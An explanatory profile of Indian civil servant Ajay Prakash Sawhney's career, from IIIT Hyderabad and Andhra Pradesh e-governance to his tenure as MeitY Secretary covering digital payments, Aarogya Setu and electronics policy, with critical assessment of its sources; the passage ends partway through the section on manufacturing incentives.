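# Ajay Prakash Sawhney: career of an Indian civil servant and IT secretary

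## Who is Ajay Prakash Sawhney, and what posts has he held?

Ajay Prakash Sawhney (born 4 February 1962) is a retired Indian civil servant. From June 2017 to February 2022 he was Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for national policy on computing, electronics manufacturing, the internet and digital public services. The Secretary is the ministry's most senior official and works under its minister, a politician. Sawhney came to the job after 33 years in the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the country's senior civil service, working for both the southern state of Andhra Pradesh and the national government in New Delhi.

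### The service and the post of Secretary

IAS officers fill most of the senior administrative posts in India, both in the states and in New Delhi. A national commission selects recruits through a yearly competitive examination. An officer's batch is the year they entered the service, which for Sawhney was 1984. Batch matters throughout a career because promotion depends largely on seniority, and the government usually considers officers of the same batch for a higher rank at about the same time.

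The national government also assigns each recruit permanently to a state, known as the officer's cadre. Sawhney's is Andhra Pradesh. A typical officer starts in junior field postings in their state, then runs a district as its Collector, and later moves to the state capital to head a department. Officers are generalists, so one may run health for two years and then information technology for three.

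States sometimes lend their officers to the national government, an arrangement known as central deputation. In a central ministry, a Joint Secretary runs one wing, an Additional Secretary ranks above the Joint Secretaries, and the Secretary heads the ministry. States use some of the same titles for different ranks, and a state Secretary ranks below a Principal Secretary. Sawhney was Secretary for information technology in Andhra Pradesh many years before he became Secretary of MeitY, and the state post was much more junior.

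Promotion to Secretary in New Delhi depends on selection as well as seniority. The government screens officers and places those it finds suitable on a panel, and the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, headed by the prime minister, then picks from it. The Indian press reported in early May 2017 that the government had cleared officers of the 1984 and 1985 batches for Secretary-level posts. Sawhney took over at MeitY about seven weeks later.

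The minister has formal authority over a ministry's business, approves its policy, takes larger proposals to the Cabinet and answers for the ministry in Parliament. The Secretary is the minister's principal adviser and runs the organisation. He directs its staff, decides the cases that the minister has delegated to him, accounts for its spending and makes sure officials carry out what the minister or the Cabinet has decided. More junior officials start most proposals as files and send them up to the Secretary, who can rewrite them, send them back or recommend them. If the minister disagrees with the Secretary, the minister's decision stands.

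So a Secretary can have a great deal of influence while a major scheme is being drafted and again when officials carry it out, but he does not take the decision to approve it. The public usually does not see the file that would show whose idea a scheme was, which makes some published descriptions of Sawhney hard to check. ET Edge's *Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, a speaker profile from a conference organiser, credits him with initiating the Production Linked Incentive, a subsidy for manufacturers tied to their added sales of Indian-made goods. He may well have pushed for it from an early stage, but a scheme of that size needed the Cabinet's approval.

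Sawhney served under two ministers. Ravi Shankar Prasad held the portfolio when Sawhney arrived, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, a former IAS officer, succeeded Prasad on 7 July 2021. Sawhney served roughly four years under Prasad and less than eight months under Vaishnaw.

### Posts from 1984 to 2022

Public information about Sawhney's career comes mostly from short profiles of uneven quality. The Secretariat's *Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, an entry in a news site's tracker of civil servants, gives his birth date, batch, cadre and the exact start and end dates of his MeitY term, but it is privately compiled, not a government record. ET Edge has the fullest list of posts but dates only the last. *Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, from the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, is three lines long and contains no praise. *H.E. Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, a profile from the Internet Governance Forum,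 the United Nations forum on internet policy, dates the start of his government career to 1984 and gives his MeitY term as June 2017 to February 2022.

Two further profiles match the text of a volunteer-written online biography of Sawhney, so they add almost nothing to it and don't independently confirm its claims. SEMICON India's *Ajay Sawhney*, from a semiconductor industry conference, repeats the biography nearly word for word, including the odd phrase "starting stone" for his work on electronics policy. IndiaAI's *Shri. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, on the government's artificial intelligence portal, uses the same sentences with synonyms swapped in, changing his "success in shaping the conceptual model" of a new institute to his "triumph in moulding the conceptual paradigm".

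That matters because the shared text was carelessly written. It lists work on the payment systems BHIM and UPI (Unified Payments Interface, for instant transfers between bank accounts by phone) under a job it dates to 2010–2012, but India launched both systems in 2016. The year ranges that circulate for two of his earlier posts also come from this text, so the table below marks them as approximate.

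One of the earlier entries has firmer support, from a formal company document of the time. IndianOil, the state-controlled refiner and fuel retailer, listed A. P. Sawhney in its 2015–16 annual report as a Government Nominee Director, an official whom the government puts on a company's board to represent it as shareholder. The list gives a joining or leaving date for every director who came or went during the year. It gives neither for Sawhney, so he probably held the seat throughout. The report supports one of the three oil company boards in ET Edge's list, which is some reason to trust the other two.

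| Dates | Post | Government | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Entered the IAS, Andhra Pradesh cadre | | The Secretariat |
| Undated | District Collector and Magistrate | Andhra Pradesh | The Secretariat |
| About 1999–2005 | Secretary, IT and Communications; officer for the new IIIT Hyderabad | Andhra Pradesh | ET Edge for the department and his work on the institute; IndiaAI for the years |
| Undated | Principal Secretary, Health | Andhra Pradesh | ET Edge |
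| About 2010–2012 | President and CEO, National e-Governance Division | India | DSCI for the post; SEMICON India for the years |
| 2014 | Principal Secretary to the Chief Minister | Andhra Pradesh | ET Edge for the post |
| In post in 2015–16 | Additional Secretary, Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas | India | DSCI for the post; the year inferred from his board seat |
| 2015–16, perhaps longer | Government Nominee Director, Indian Oil | India | IndianOil |
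| Undated | Board member, ONGC and Oil India, two state-controlled oil producers | India | ET Edge |
| 23 June 2017 to 28 February 2022 | Secretary, MeitY | India | The Secretariat |
| Until 14 October 2018 | Additional charge as Secretary, Department of Telecommunications | India | Press reports of October 2018 |

Sawhney held the board seats because of his petroleum ministry post. Ministries ordinarily nominate serving officials to the boards of companies they oversee, so a seat reflects an official's post more than their expertise.

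Sawhney held the telecommunications post only temporarily, as an "additional charge" on top of his own job. He took it on because the telecom secretary, Aruna Sundararajan, had gone on leave for fifteen days. Sundararajan had also been his predecessor at MeitY.

The record is least detailed for his first fifteen years. The Secretariat lists him as a District Collector but doesn't give the district or the year. It also says he was at some point a Joint Secretary and a Managing Director, but doesn't name the ministry or the company. The Internet Governance Forum credits him with adult literacy campaigns but doesn't date them. These are ordinary postings for an officer of his generation, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but without dates they cannot be put in order.

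### Education

The Secretariat describes Sawhney as a mechanical engineering graduate, and the Internet Governance Forum calls him an engineer by qualification. Neither mentions where he studied, and other published accounts conflict on this.

IndiaAI lists him as an alumnus of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi. The volunteer-written biography says he studied instead at the Indian Railways Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering, where the state railways train their engineers. A mechanical engineer could have come from either school. He may have attended both, but no published account lists both.

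IIT Delhi is slightly more likely to be correct. The IndiaAI portal otherwise follows the volunteer biography closely, so whoever wrote its entry seems to have had a separate reason to depart from it here. The page does not include that reason, and appearing on a government website does not alone make the detail an official record. His service record or the institute's register of graduates would settle the matter.

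### Retirement and succession

Several accounts place the end of Sawhney's term in February 2022. The one exception is Tech Observer's *Top IAS Alkesh Kumar Sharma is new MeitY Secretary*, a trade press report on the appointment of his successor, which gives his retirement date as 31 March.

IAS officers retire on the last day of the month in which they turn 60. Sawhney turned 60 on 4 February 2022, so his last day in service was 28 February. The government can extend a Secretary's service past 60, and a one-month extension would explain the later date, but none of the reports on his departure mentions one.

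Reports of the handover also point to February, so Tech Observer most likely got the month wrong. Elets eGov, a magazine on government technology, reported during March that Sawhney had already retired. According to Electronics B2B, the personnel department issued the order filling his post on a Monday, with immediate effect, as one of several appointments to cover retirements. That fits 28 February 2022, a Monday, better than 31 March, a Thursday, but it is weak evidence because the order could also have been issued on a Monday in March.

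The government had no permanent successor ready, so it gave additional charge of MeitY to K. Rajaraman, a 1989-batch officer of the Tamil Nadu cadre who was already Secretary of the Department of Telecommunications. Later in 2022 it chose Alkesh Kumar Sharma, a 1990-batch officer of the Kerala cadre, who moved from the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that coordinates the ministries. S. Krishnan, who had been running Tamil Nadu's industries department, succeeded Sharma on 11 September 2023.

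In a 2023 report on Krishnan's appointment, India TV wrongly said that he would replace Sawhney and that Sawhney had become chairman of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, which regulates the country's phone and internet companies. Sawhney had left the ministry a year and a half earlier, and Krishnan took over from Sharma. The government appointed Anil Kumar Lahoti, a former head of the Railway Board, as the regulator's chairman in January 2024. The report also wrongly described Krishnan as Secretary of the national personnel department when he was working in Tamil Nadu.

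### Since 2022

Since he retired, Sawhney's documented public activity has been at conferences and forums. ET Edge listed him as a retired IAS officer and former Secretary for its 2025 Datacon Summit, a data centre industry event. SEMICON India, DSCI and the Internet Governance Forum also have profiles of him as a former Secretary, but the profiles do not show what he did there or whether he held a position in any of these organisations.

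None of these profiles lists a company directorship, advisory post or new government appointment after February 2022. Retired Secretaries often take such positions, so he may hold one that the organisers left out of his speaker's biography. Readers can check for directorships in India's public register of company directors.

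## What did he do in Andhra Pradesh and Delhi before 2017?

The first of Sawhney's jobs recorded in much detail is the founding of the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad) in 1998, fourteen years after he joined the service. Hyderabad was then the capital of Andhra Pradesh.

### IIIT Hyderabad

N. Chandrababu Naidu, chief minister from 1995 to 2004, wanted to make Hyderabad a centre of the software industry, but employers complained about the quality of engineers from the older universities. His government decided to found an institute whose graduates would help attract investors. IIIT Hyderabad's *25 Years Of IIITH*, a collection of memories from founders and early staff, describes the institute as an autonomous, non-profit partnership of government and private companies.

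The state had built a 66-acre complex for the offices and courts of Ranga Reddy district, and it let the institute use the site as a campus for a nominal rent. The founders converted the buildings into classrooms and laboratories in 100 days, and the first 50 students lived in quarters meant for judges. Teaching began on 2 September 1998. The government did not pay for research, so professors usually raised that money from companies. Vishal Garg, the institute's first faculty hire, recalls in IIIT Hyderabad's *A Fond Farewell For A First Hire* that the institute had no official degree to offer, no permanent faculty and no market within nearly 12 kilometres.

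Several people shared the work. Naidu backed the project and chose the officials. R. Chandrashekhar, then the state's IT secretary, also ran the state corporation that develops industrial estates. J.R.K. Rao assisted him there with new projects. Randeep Sudan was the key official in the chief minister's office. Raj Reddy, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chaired the governing council and wanted the institute to do research from the start.

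Sawhney was Special Officer, responsible for structures, administration and operations. He worked closely with Narendra Ahuja, the first Director, and Rajeev Sangal, a professor who influenced much of the teaching. He invited C.N. Kaul to give the first lecture, on mathematics, and brought in six state officials to run the administration. P.J. Narayanan, an early professor who later became Director, says the institute owes its flexibility as much to the structure they set up as to its academics. Garg remembers that when he showed Sawhney a brochure he had made to interest employers in the first graduates, Sawhney threw it in the bin and then gave him detailed comments.

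Accounts differ on who ran the institute before Ahuja. The anniversary history calls Rao the first "director-in-charge", but Kaul, in the same piece, remembers Sawhney as acting director. They may have held the job one after the other, or Kaul may have assumed that the man who hired him was in charge.

These recollections are friendly and were published some 25 years later, but they are fairly specific and come from people who worked with Sawhney. They support the Internet Governance Forum profile's statement that he "led the setting up" of the institute, if that means the administrative side. They don't really support IndiaAI's claim that the institute's concept was his. The founders trace the emphasis on research to Reddy and Sangal, and the faculty remember working out the curriculum among themselves.

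### When he was the state's IT secretary

IndiaAI gives a single range, 1999–2005, for both Sawhney's work at the institute and his time as IT secretary. The start year is wrong for the institute, since he was already there in 1998, and probably wrong for the department too.

Sawhney most likely took over the IT department some time after August 2002 and stayed until about 2005. Chandrashekhar, who was IT secretary in 1998, moved to the national government in about 2002. In August 2002 a Principal Secretary answered the auditors for the department. This was almost certainly not Sawhney, because IAS officers usually reach that rank after about 25 years and he had served for 18. By 2006 the head of the department was a Secretary, the lower rank listed in Sawhney's profiles.

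One recollection suggests that he started earlier. In its story about the brochure, IIIT Hyderabad calls him "the then IT Secretary", and the events must date from 2001 or early 2002 because the first class graduated in 2002. The writer may have used a title Sawhney acquired a little later, or Sawhney could have been a Secretary in the department under a Principal Secretary.

The dates also weaken IndiaAI's claim that, as IT secretary, he brought in investment from Microsoft and from the Indian firms Wipro and TCS. Microsoft opened its Hyderabad development centre in 1998, under Chandrashekhar. From July 2000 the official responsible for promoting IT investment was Rajat Kumar, a joint secretary whom the trade magazine Dataquest interviewed for *We have a large IT presence*. Sawhney did not start the boom, though he may well have helped to persuade companies to expand later.

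### e-Seva

The state's best-known computing project in these years was e-Seva ("seva" means service), which was meant to let people pay bills and deal with several government offices at one counter. The state piloted the idea in December 1999, decided in June 2000 to extend it across Hyderabad and its twin city, Secunderabad, and opened the new service on 25 August 2001.

Customers could pay electricity, water or telephone bills, book bus tickets or apply for birth certificates at any counter in any centre. The clerk's terminal was connected to servers at a central data centre, which were connected to the computers of the departments and utilities. The water board's records changed as soon as a customer paid, while the electricity and telephone companies updated theirs in a batch at the end of the day. The state provided the buildings, and a private company supplied the equipment and software,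 which it was to hand over free after five years. Customers paid no service charge, and the company earned a fee on each transaction, which was Rs 3.95 for a utility bill.

Use of the eSeva centres grew quickly, from about 600 transactions a day in August 2001 to 3,202 a day in March 2002, according to *Information Technology Audit of eSeva* by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. By August 2002 there were 21 centres, which had taken almost Rs 3 billion in 2.4 million transactions. *E-Governance Initiatives*, a catalogue of Indian projects on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists 118 services and puts total collections at close to Rs 20 billion by the end of February 2003, which would be almost a sevenfold rise in six months. Such a rise is possible, because the state was opening centres in other districts and the electricity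 company had closed its own cash counters, but the audit ends too early to check it.

The auditors thought the idea was good but poorly executed. The state had done no feasibility study and had started spending without the legislature's approval. It had planned to hire two competing operators, then gave every centre to one. The selection was also irregular. After opening the price bids of four shortlisted firms, officials changed the conditions and asked for new prices. The evaluation committee, with three of its ten members present, then revised the technical scores and gave the highest to the firm that had originally come last. That firm won the contract by matching the lower price of a rival, Tata Consultancy Services, which nobody had asked to reduce its price further.

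The state also had little control over the system once it was running. It had not obtained the source code, so it could not check what the software did. Data travelled unencrypted between the centres and the data centre. The program had no way to cancel a mistaken entry, so the operator's database administrator deleted such entries, which would have made fraud hard to detect. For January to March 2002, the auditors found 24,176 electricity payments, worth more than Rs 180 million, that were in e-Seva's database but not in the electricity company's. They blamed faulty updating between the two systems and did not allege theft. The department replied that e-Seva had no precedent and that it was learning by experiment.

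Jaju, a later IT secretary of the state, saw a more basic limit, writing in *Mee Seva at the heart of the NeGPs* that e-Seva had spared people the drudgery of paying at several counters but still worked as a "post-office". For example, the audit found that the centres took requests for birth and death certificates but could not issue them online, although the state was paying the operator the online-service rate.

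The auditors do not name Sawhney. The state designed e-Seva, chose the operator and opened the first centres, probably before he headed the department, so he was probably not responsible for the tender. He may have overseen some of the expansion to other towns.

### Electronic procurement

Sawhney's dates fit better with the state's electronic procurement system, which moved government tenders online. A cabinet sub-committee recommended the system in September 2001, and the state signed a contract with a private company, C1 India, in June 2002. The portal opened in January 2003 with a few departments and agencies, and in July 2004 the state ordered all departments to use it for larger purchases. Naidu had lost the state election two months earlier, so the new government evidently wanted to keep the project.

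Under paper tendering, bidders had to collect documents from officials and deliver their offers in person. According to Bikshapathi and Raghuveer in *Implementation of e-procurement in the Government of Andhra Pradesh*, this allowed officials to do favours and gave rival contractors a chance to threaten each other or fix prices. On the portal, anyone could download the documents free. A supplier proved its identity with a digital certificate and submitted an encrypted bid, and the department could not see who had bid until it opened the offers at the set time. The software was then supposed to compare each bid with the conditions of the tender.

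By March 2007 the portal had handled 29,400 tenders worth about Rs 451 billion, or $10 billion. Bikshapathi and Raghuveer say that it cut the time a tender took from 120–180 days to 36 and saved the state about Rs 28 billion in four years. Both were IT department officials, and Bikshapathi managed the project.

The savings figure is weak because it is the gap between a department's estimate of a contract's cost and the price it agreed to pay. Contractors often bid below the estimate in paper tenders too, so only a comparison with earlier tenders would show how much the portal itself saved. The numbers also don't fit together very well. Bikshapathi and Raghuveer report savings of 20 percent in the first year and around 8 percent later, but Rs 28 billion is only about 6 percent of the value of all the tenders. Perhaps their percentages exclude tenders that had not yet led to a contract.

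The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Information Technology Audit of eProcurement* covers the system up to mid-2006 and is much less favourable. Two years after the order to use the portal, only 10 of 30 departments and 58 of 134 municipal bodies were using it. The state bus company, which was supposed to be in the pilot, had not started. Officials still compared bidders' qualifications by hand because the software needed an up-to-date database of contractors, which the state didn't have. Bikshapathi and Raghuveer describe automatic evaluation as a success, but they also list the contractor database among their future plans, which suggests that the auditors were right.

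Bikshapathi and Raghuveer also say that anonymous bidding had ended cartels. The auditors disagreed, because bidders still had to bring a bank draft for their deposit and paper copies of other documents to the department before it would open their prices. Between 20 and 60 suppliers would bid online for a tender, but in most of the cases the auditors listed, only one to three handed in the papers. The auditors did not prove that contractors had agreed among themselves who would follow through, but they showed that the system could not rule it out.

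The portal also had security problems. Of 59,312 bid records the auditors examined, 39,647 had no digitally signed price, so there was no reliable proof of what those suppliers had offered. The state had not commissioned the independent security audit that its contract required. Departments were also not using the portal for projects with World Bank loans.

Sawhney probably headed the department for part of this period, including the wider launch in 2004. If so, some of the early faults also occurred while he was in charge. However, neither the auditors nor the project's own officials mention him, so their accounts do not show what he decided. ET Edge says he "spearheaded" several e-governance projects in the state but does not name them.

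### The National e-Governance Division and the Aadhaar claim

Sawhney worked for the national government from about 2010 to 2012 as President and CEO of the National e-Governance Division (NeGD). The division helped carry out the National e-Governance Plan, which the government approved in 2006 to put public services across the country online. It advised ministries and states on their projects, examined proposals and trained officials.

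Chandrashekhar, his former colleague in Hyderabad, had become Secretary of the national IT department in June 2009. In an interview from about 2010, he told Samir Sachdeva of the magazine Governance Now that the original plan was to create a separate national agency. Some people in the government did not want to create a new body immediately, so they put NeGD inside Media Lab Asia, an existing non-profit company, and planned to decide after a few years whether to make it independent.

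By then much of the plan's basic infrastructure was in place. Nearly 20 states were extending their government networks to the level below the district, and 70 to 75 percent of a planned 100,000 village service centres had been set up. The services were further behind, and Chandrashekhar's priorities for 2010–11 were to offer more of them and make them secure. NeGD was supporting this programme when Sawhney took over. His own part in it is hard to judge because the DSCI and ET Edge profiles give his title but don't describe any of his decisions.

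Work on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, began before Sawhney's dates at NeGD. In January 2009, the government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India to build the system. It placed the authority under the Planning Commission, not the IT department, and appointed Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, to lead it. The authority issued the first number in September 2010. The volunteer-written biography and SEMICON India, which repeats its claim, are therefore wrong to say that Sawhney's work in 2010–2012 was the starting point for Aadhaar. They also say that this work was the starting point for digital payments on government portals.

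The biography's claim about the payment system UPI is also wrong. UPI did not start until 2016, and the National Payments Corporation of India, a company that the central bank and the banks' association had founded in 2008, built it. NeGD may well have helped government websites accept online payments or encouraged departments to use Aadhaar, but that would have been work on applications of the two systems. The mistake may have come from his later job, because the government moved the Aadhaar authority to the IT department in 2015, so it was part of his ministry when he became Secretary.

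### Health and the chief minister's office

ET Edge gives no details of Sawhney's time as Andhra Pradesh's Principal Secretary for health. He would have reached that rank in about 2009, so he most likely held the job between his return from NeGD in about 2012 and his next known post in 2014.

Naidu became chief minister again in June 2014, just after the national government split Andhra Pradesh to create the new state of Telangana. Sawhney joined his office as a Principal Secretary, one of the officials closest to the chief minister, but held his duties for only a few months. On 11 December, the Press Trust of India news agency reported in *Principal Secy of CMO, IAS officers transferred in AP* (2014), published by Business Standard, that he had been "eased out" of his duties in November but was still in the office while he waited for a posting to the national government. Satish Chandra,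 who had worked for Naidu during Naidu's earlier time in power, replaced him.

The agency gave no reason. "Eased out" suggests that Naidu wanted him gone, but officers normally have to volunteer for a posting in New Delhi, so Sawhney may have wanted to leave too. On the day of the report, Naidu also moved A. Giridhar, another Principal Secretary, whom he had picked himself six months earlier.

### The petroleum ministry

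Sawhney next became Additional Secretary in the Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas. He had started by 22 July 2015, when he joined the board of Indian Oil as a government nominee (Business Standard, 2015). The company's annual report gives no joining date for him. He stayed on the board until he took over at MeitY almost two years later, according to Business Standard's *Indian Oil Corporation announces cessation of director* (2017).

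In 2016 he also briefly ran Oil India, a state-controlled oil producer. On 1 June the ministry gave him additional charge as the company's chairman and managing director for three months or until it found someone else (Business Standard, *Oil India announces change in director*, 2016). This may be the Managing Director post that The Secretariat lists without naming the organisation, though that entry could refer to a state corporation he ran earlier in his career.

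Oil India had been without a permanent head since June 2015, and the government's selection board had failed three times to find one. U.P. Singh, another Additional Secretary at the ministry, had been filling in until the government transferred him. Governance Now's *Ajay Sawhney to head Oil India* (2016) reports that the company's crude output had fallen for four years in a row, most recently by 6 percent to 3.245 million tonnes. Output from its older fields had dropped by 20 percent. Three months was too short for a temporary head to do much about that, and Sawhney was probably chosen more because the ministry needed an available senior official than for any expertise he had in oil.

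## What did the ministry do on digital services and electronics under him?

### Digital payments

The government had planned Sawhney's first large task at MeitY before he arrived. In November 2016 it cancelled the country's two highest-value banknotes, and the shortage of cash pushed people towards cards and phone payments. The next budget set a target for digital payments. Aruna Sundararajan, who was still IT secretary, told Deccan Herald that the IT secretary would lead a new payments mission that was about to start. MeitY launched it in June 2017 as the DigiDhan Mission. Sawhney "led" the mission, as ET Edge says, because the job came with his post.

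Several things were holding digital payments back, according to MicroSave Consulting's *Impact of DIGIDHAN Mission on India’s digital payments ecosystem* (2024), a review the ministry commissioned. Most people who paid electronically used cards, but few shops could accept them, and those that did paid a fee on each sale. Many customers also knew little about banking or computers.

The ministry promoted digital payments mainly through the banks, giving them targets and ranking them on a scorecard. MeitY's *Digital Transactions*, an answer to Parliament from about the start of 2019, lists the incentives. From January 2018, the government reimbursed banks for the merchant's fee on payments below Rs 2,000. Customers could earn up to Rs 150 by making ten payments on BHIM, the government-backed UPI app.

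India's target for the year to March 2018 was 25 billion digital payments. The ministry's monthly figures add up to 20.7 billion, nearly twice the previous year's total but 17 percent below the target. Entrackr, a business news site, reported a slightly lower count and a new target of 30 billion. MicroSave Consulting says the 25 billion target was surpassed, but it compares the target with the total for 2023–24.

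UPI was tiny when Sawhney started, with 10.35 million payments in June 2017, according to the operator's count quoted by IBEF, a government-backed trade promotion body. In February 2022, his last month, it handled 4.53 billion payments worth Rs 8.27 trillion, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators*. Its share of India's digital payments had grown from under 1 percent to about two-thirds. UPI has kept growing, and IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports 24.72 billion payments in November 2026.

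It is hard to tell how much of this growth DigiDhan caused. SEMICON India credits Sawhney's policies with the "exponential growth" of digital payments, and the ministry did pay to get banks and shops started. But the National Payments Corporation of India ran UPI, and private apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay promoted it heavily. In MicroSave Consulting's survey, nearly nine in ten merchants who took digital payments said customers had urged them to after the cash shortage of 2016, before Sawhney's tenure. About 65 percent of users took to digital payments during the pandemic. The review calculates that the payments "ecosystem" grew elevenfold, but its index includes insurance and health indicators, and it does not estimate what would have happened without the mission.

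Most of Sawhney's own recorded interventions aimed to get more places to accept digital payments. In 2018 he gave officials a six-point plan at a closed meeting, according to The Banking and Finance Post's *Centre moots six-point action plan to boost e-payments*. One point was to display UPI codes at every government cash counter. In March 2021 he told bankers that only 10 to 15 million of India's 60 million merchants took digital payments, PTI reported. He thought QR codes, which a shop can print, would reach the rest more easily than card machines.

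He seems to have been right about the technology. In the year to February 2022, the number of UPI codes rose from 88 million to 160 million, while the number of card terminals rose from 4.7 million to 5.8 million. But the number of codes overstates the number of merchants, because one shop can display several, and there were already more codes than merchants when he spoke.

He also asked the banks to make QR codes financially attractive to merchants. This was awkward for the banks, since the government had abolished merchant fees on UPI payments in 2020 and the banks earned little from them. In 2023 the government was still budgeting incentives to offset this, worth Rs 26 billion.

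The ministry also ran a scheme to teach digital skills to one person in each of 60 million rural households by March 2019. Trainees were supposed to make at least five electronic payments. Shortly before the deadline, only about 19 million people had completed the training. The total reached 63.9 million by March 2024, according to *The Digital India* (2026), a review by the government's Press Information Bureau.

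### DigiLocker and UMANG

DigiLocker, which the government launched in 2015, lets people keep official documents such as driving licences and school certificates on their phones. The issuing office supplies the document electronically, so anyone checking it does not have to rely on a photocopy. By March 2026, DigiLocker had about 707 million registered users and more than 8.5 billion documents.

The UMANG app, which launched in late 2017, brings together services from many departments. It started with 166 services and had 2,572 by June 2026.

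The Internet Governance Forum credits Sawhney with bringing "tremendous focus" to DigiLocker and UMANG, but mentions no particular decision. DigiLocker was two years old when he arrived, and UMANG opened about five months later, so his predecessors probably did much of the early work on UMANG too. Both platforms expanded while he was in charge and again after he left.

### Aarogya Setu

Sawhney had a much more direct role during the pandemic. On 29 March 2020, in the first week of a national lockdown, the government set up groups of senior officials under the Disaster Management Act. Sawhney chaired the technology and data group, which oversaw Aarogya Setu, a contact-tracing app that the government launched on 2 April.

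Aarogya Setu users registered with their name, age, gender, travel history and symptoms. The phone used Bluetooth to record which other users it came near, and GPS to record where it had been. If a user tested positive, the government collected this record on its server to find people who might be infected. Sawhney told Mishra (2020), in *Facebook, WhatsApp seek more data than Aarogya Setu app*, that all other contact and GPS data stayed encrypted on people's phones, and that the system automatically erased data after 30 days.

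The Hindu reported that by 11 May the app had nearly 100 million users, and the server had received the data of about 13,000 who had tested positive. India had about 67,000 confirmed cases by then, so the server had data on perhaps one in five.

Officials also used the app to look for outbreaks. Press Information Bureau's *Technology and Data Management* (2020), a set of slides from Sawhney's group, describes how software combined confirmed patients' movements in the 15 days before their tests with the places where other users had reported symptoms. The software then graded postal areas by how urgently officials should check them. The Wire quotes Sawhney as saying that the government had sent 697 potential hotspots to states and districts. Some of these warnings may have been false.

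The slides seem to conflict with Sawhney's assurance about GPS data. They say that the app recorded self-assessments with latitude and longitude, and that officials could obtain a list of device IDs "convertible to mobile numbers" for people with symptoms in an area. The government apparently received the locations of some users who had not tested positive, and it could identify them.

Minutes of the group's meetings show that some officials also had concerns. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation, obtained the minutes through a freedom of information request, and Garg and Jain of the foundation describe them in *Internal govt documents provide insight*. The group decided that state and district officers should be able to see the contacts of confirmed patients through a separate national portal. An official from the Indian Council of Medical Research warned that many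 agencies were sharing sensitive laboratory data and needed clear rules. Another official raised the problem of false alarms when the app did not register that a patient had left hospital.

Most contact-tracing apps abroad did not use GPS because of its effect on privacy. Sawhney said India needed location data to see where the virus was spreading because it was the size of a continent and had relatively few smartphones. He also said that WhatsApp and Facebook asked for far more access to a phone. But people could choose whether to use WhatsApp, while the home ministry had ordered all employees in India on 1 May to use Aarogya Setu. It softened the order later that month.

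Critics also objected that no law specifically governed the app. On 11 May Sawhney issued rules for its data in the Government of India's *The Aarogya Setu Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020* (2020). B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge who had led the drafting of a data protection bill, called it "highly objectionable" for the executive to do this by order, according to The Week's *Justice B.N. Srikrishna questions Aarogya Setu data collection protocol* (2020). Sawhney thought the disaster laws were sufficient and said the priority was to deal with the epidemic. Garg and Jain doubt that these laws were sufficient, because the Disaster Management Act does not mention such groups or, in their reading, allow the government to delegate powers to them. India had no general data protection law at the time, so the officials running the app also wrote most of its rules.

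The ministry conceded more on the source code. In the interview published on 11 May, Sawhney said that if he opened it, some 50,000 people might start criticising it and his team would spend too much time responding. The government published the phone app's code on 26 May. Sharma (2020), of the think tank Carnegie India, called this the right step but said there was more to do on security and privacy. The server code came out only in November, when the ministry said it would clear up any remaining doubts, as DT Next reported. The server code mattered more to the dispute about location data, because officials combined that data with other records on the server.

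In August 2020 Saurav Das asked for the files on who had proposed, approved and built the app, and the ministry handled his request badly. MeitY passed it to the National e-Governance Division, which took almost two months to reply that the matter did not concern it. The National Informatics Centre, the government agency that had developed the app, said it did not hold the file. In *Saurav Das vs Deptt Of Information Technology* (Sarna, 2020), the information commissioner hearing the complaint called the officials' failure to explain who had created the app "extremely preposterous". She ordered four of them to show why she should not penalise them, and sent a copy of the order to Sawhney, as Secretary of MeitY.

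At the next hearing, on 24 November, the officials apologised. They said they had nothing to hide and that the information had been scattered across several offices. Much of it was already public, and the ministry had now put one officer in charge of all such requests. Poor coordination is believable, but the ministry's Secretary chaired the group that oversaw the app, so its officials should have known where to ask. The ministry had released the group's minutes to the Internet Freedom Foundation two weeks before the hearing.

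In May 2020 Sawhney said there was no plan to make the app permanent, though the government might use parts of it for a larger health system. The government has since turned the app into a general health app. Members of Parliament were still asking MeitY in 2022 and the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare in 2023 whether the government had deleted the pandemic data.

### CoWIN

India used the CoWIN system to manage its Covid vaccinations, which began on 16 January 2021. The country had to give most adults two doses while vaccine was scarce, and needed to know who had received which dose and where. People could book appointments on CoWIN, staff at the vaccination centre recorded each dose, and the system issued a certificate with a QR code. Officials also used it to plan sessions and track supplies.

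When vaccination opened to people aged 18 to 44 in May 2021, they had to book online at first. This favoured people with smartphones and good internet connections, and the Supreme Court questioned whether it was fair to everyone else. The government began allowing registration at public vaccination centres later that month.

CoWIN eventually managed more than 2.2 billion doses, most of them before Sawhney retired, and the government now promotes it as a model for other countries. The Internet Governance Forum lists it among the platforms he focused on. But he had less control over it than over Aarogya Setu, because the health ministry ran the vaccination campaign and R.S. Sharma, the head of the National Health Authority, led work on the platform.

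### Electronics manufacturing

India bought far more electronics than it made, and many of its factories only assembled imported parts. The National Policy on Electronics 2019 aimed to make the country a global centre for designing and manufacturing electronics, including core components such as chips, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Steps taken by the Government to promote the electronics hardware manufacturing sector*. In May 2018 Sawhney said he expected the policy in about two months, but the Cabinet approved it only in February 2019. The 2019 policy replaced one from 2012, so SEMICON India is wrong to call his work the starting point of electronics reform.

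The policy set a target of $400 billion (then about Rs 26 trillion) in turnover by 2025. According to official figures, electronics production had reached about Rs 12 trillion by March 2026, less than half the target. India has nevertheless become the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones.

The government's main tool was the Production Linked Incentive (PLI), which started with mobile phones and certain components in April 2020. It pays a company a percentage of the increase in its sales over those of a fixed base year. For the phone scheme, the base year was 2019–20, and the rate began at 6 percent and fell to 4 percent by the fifth year.

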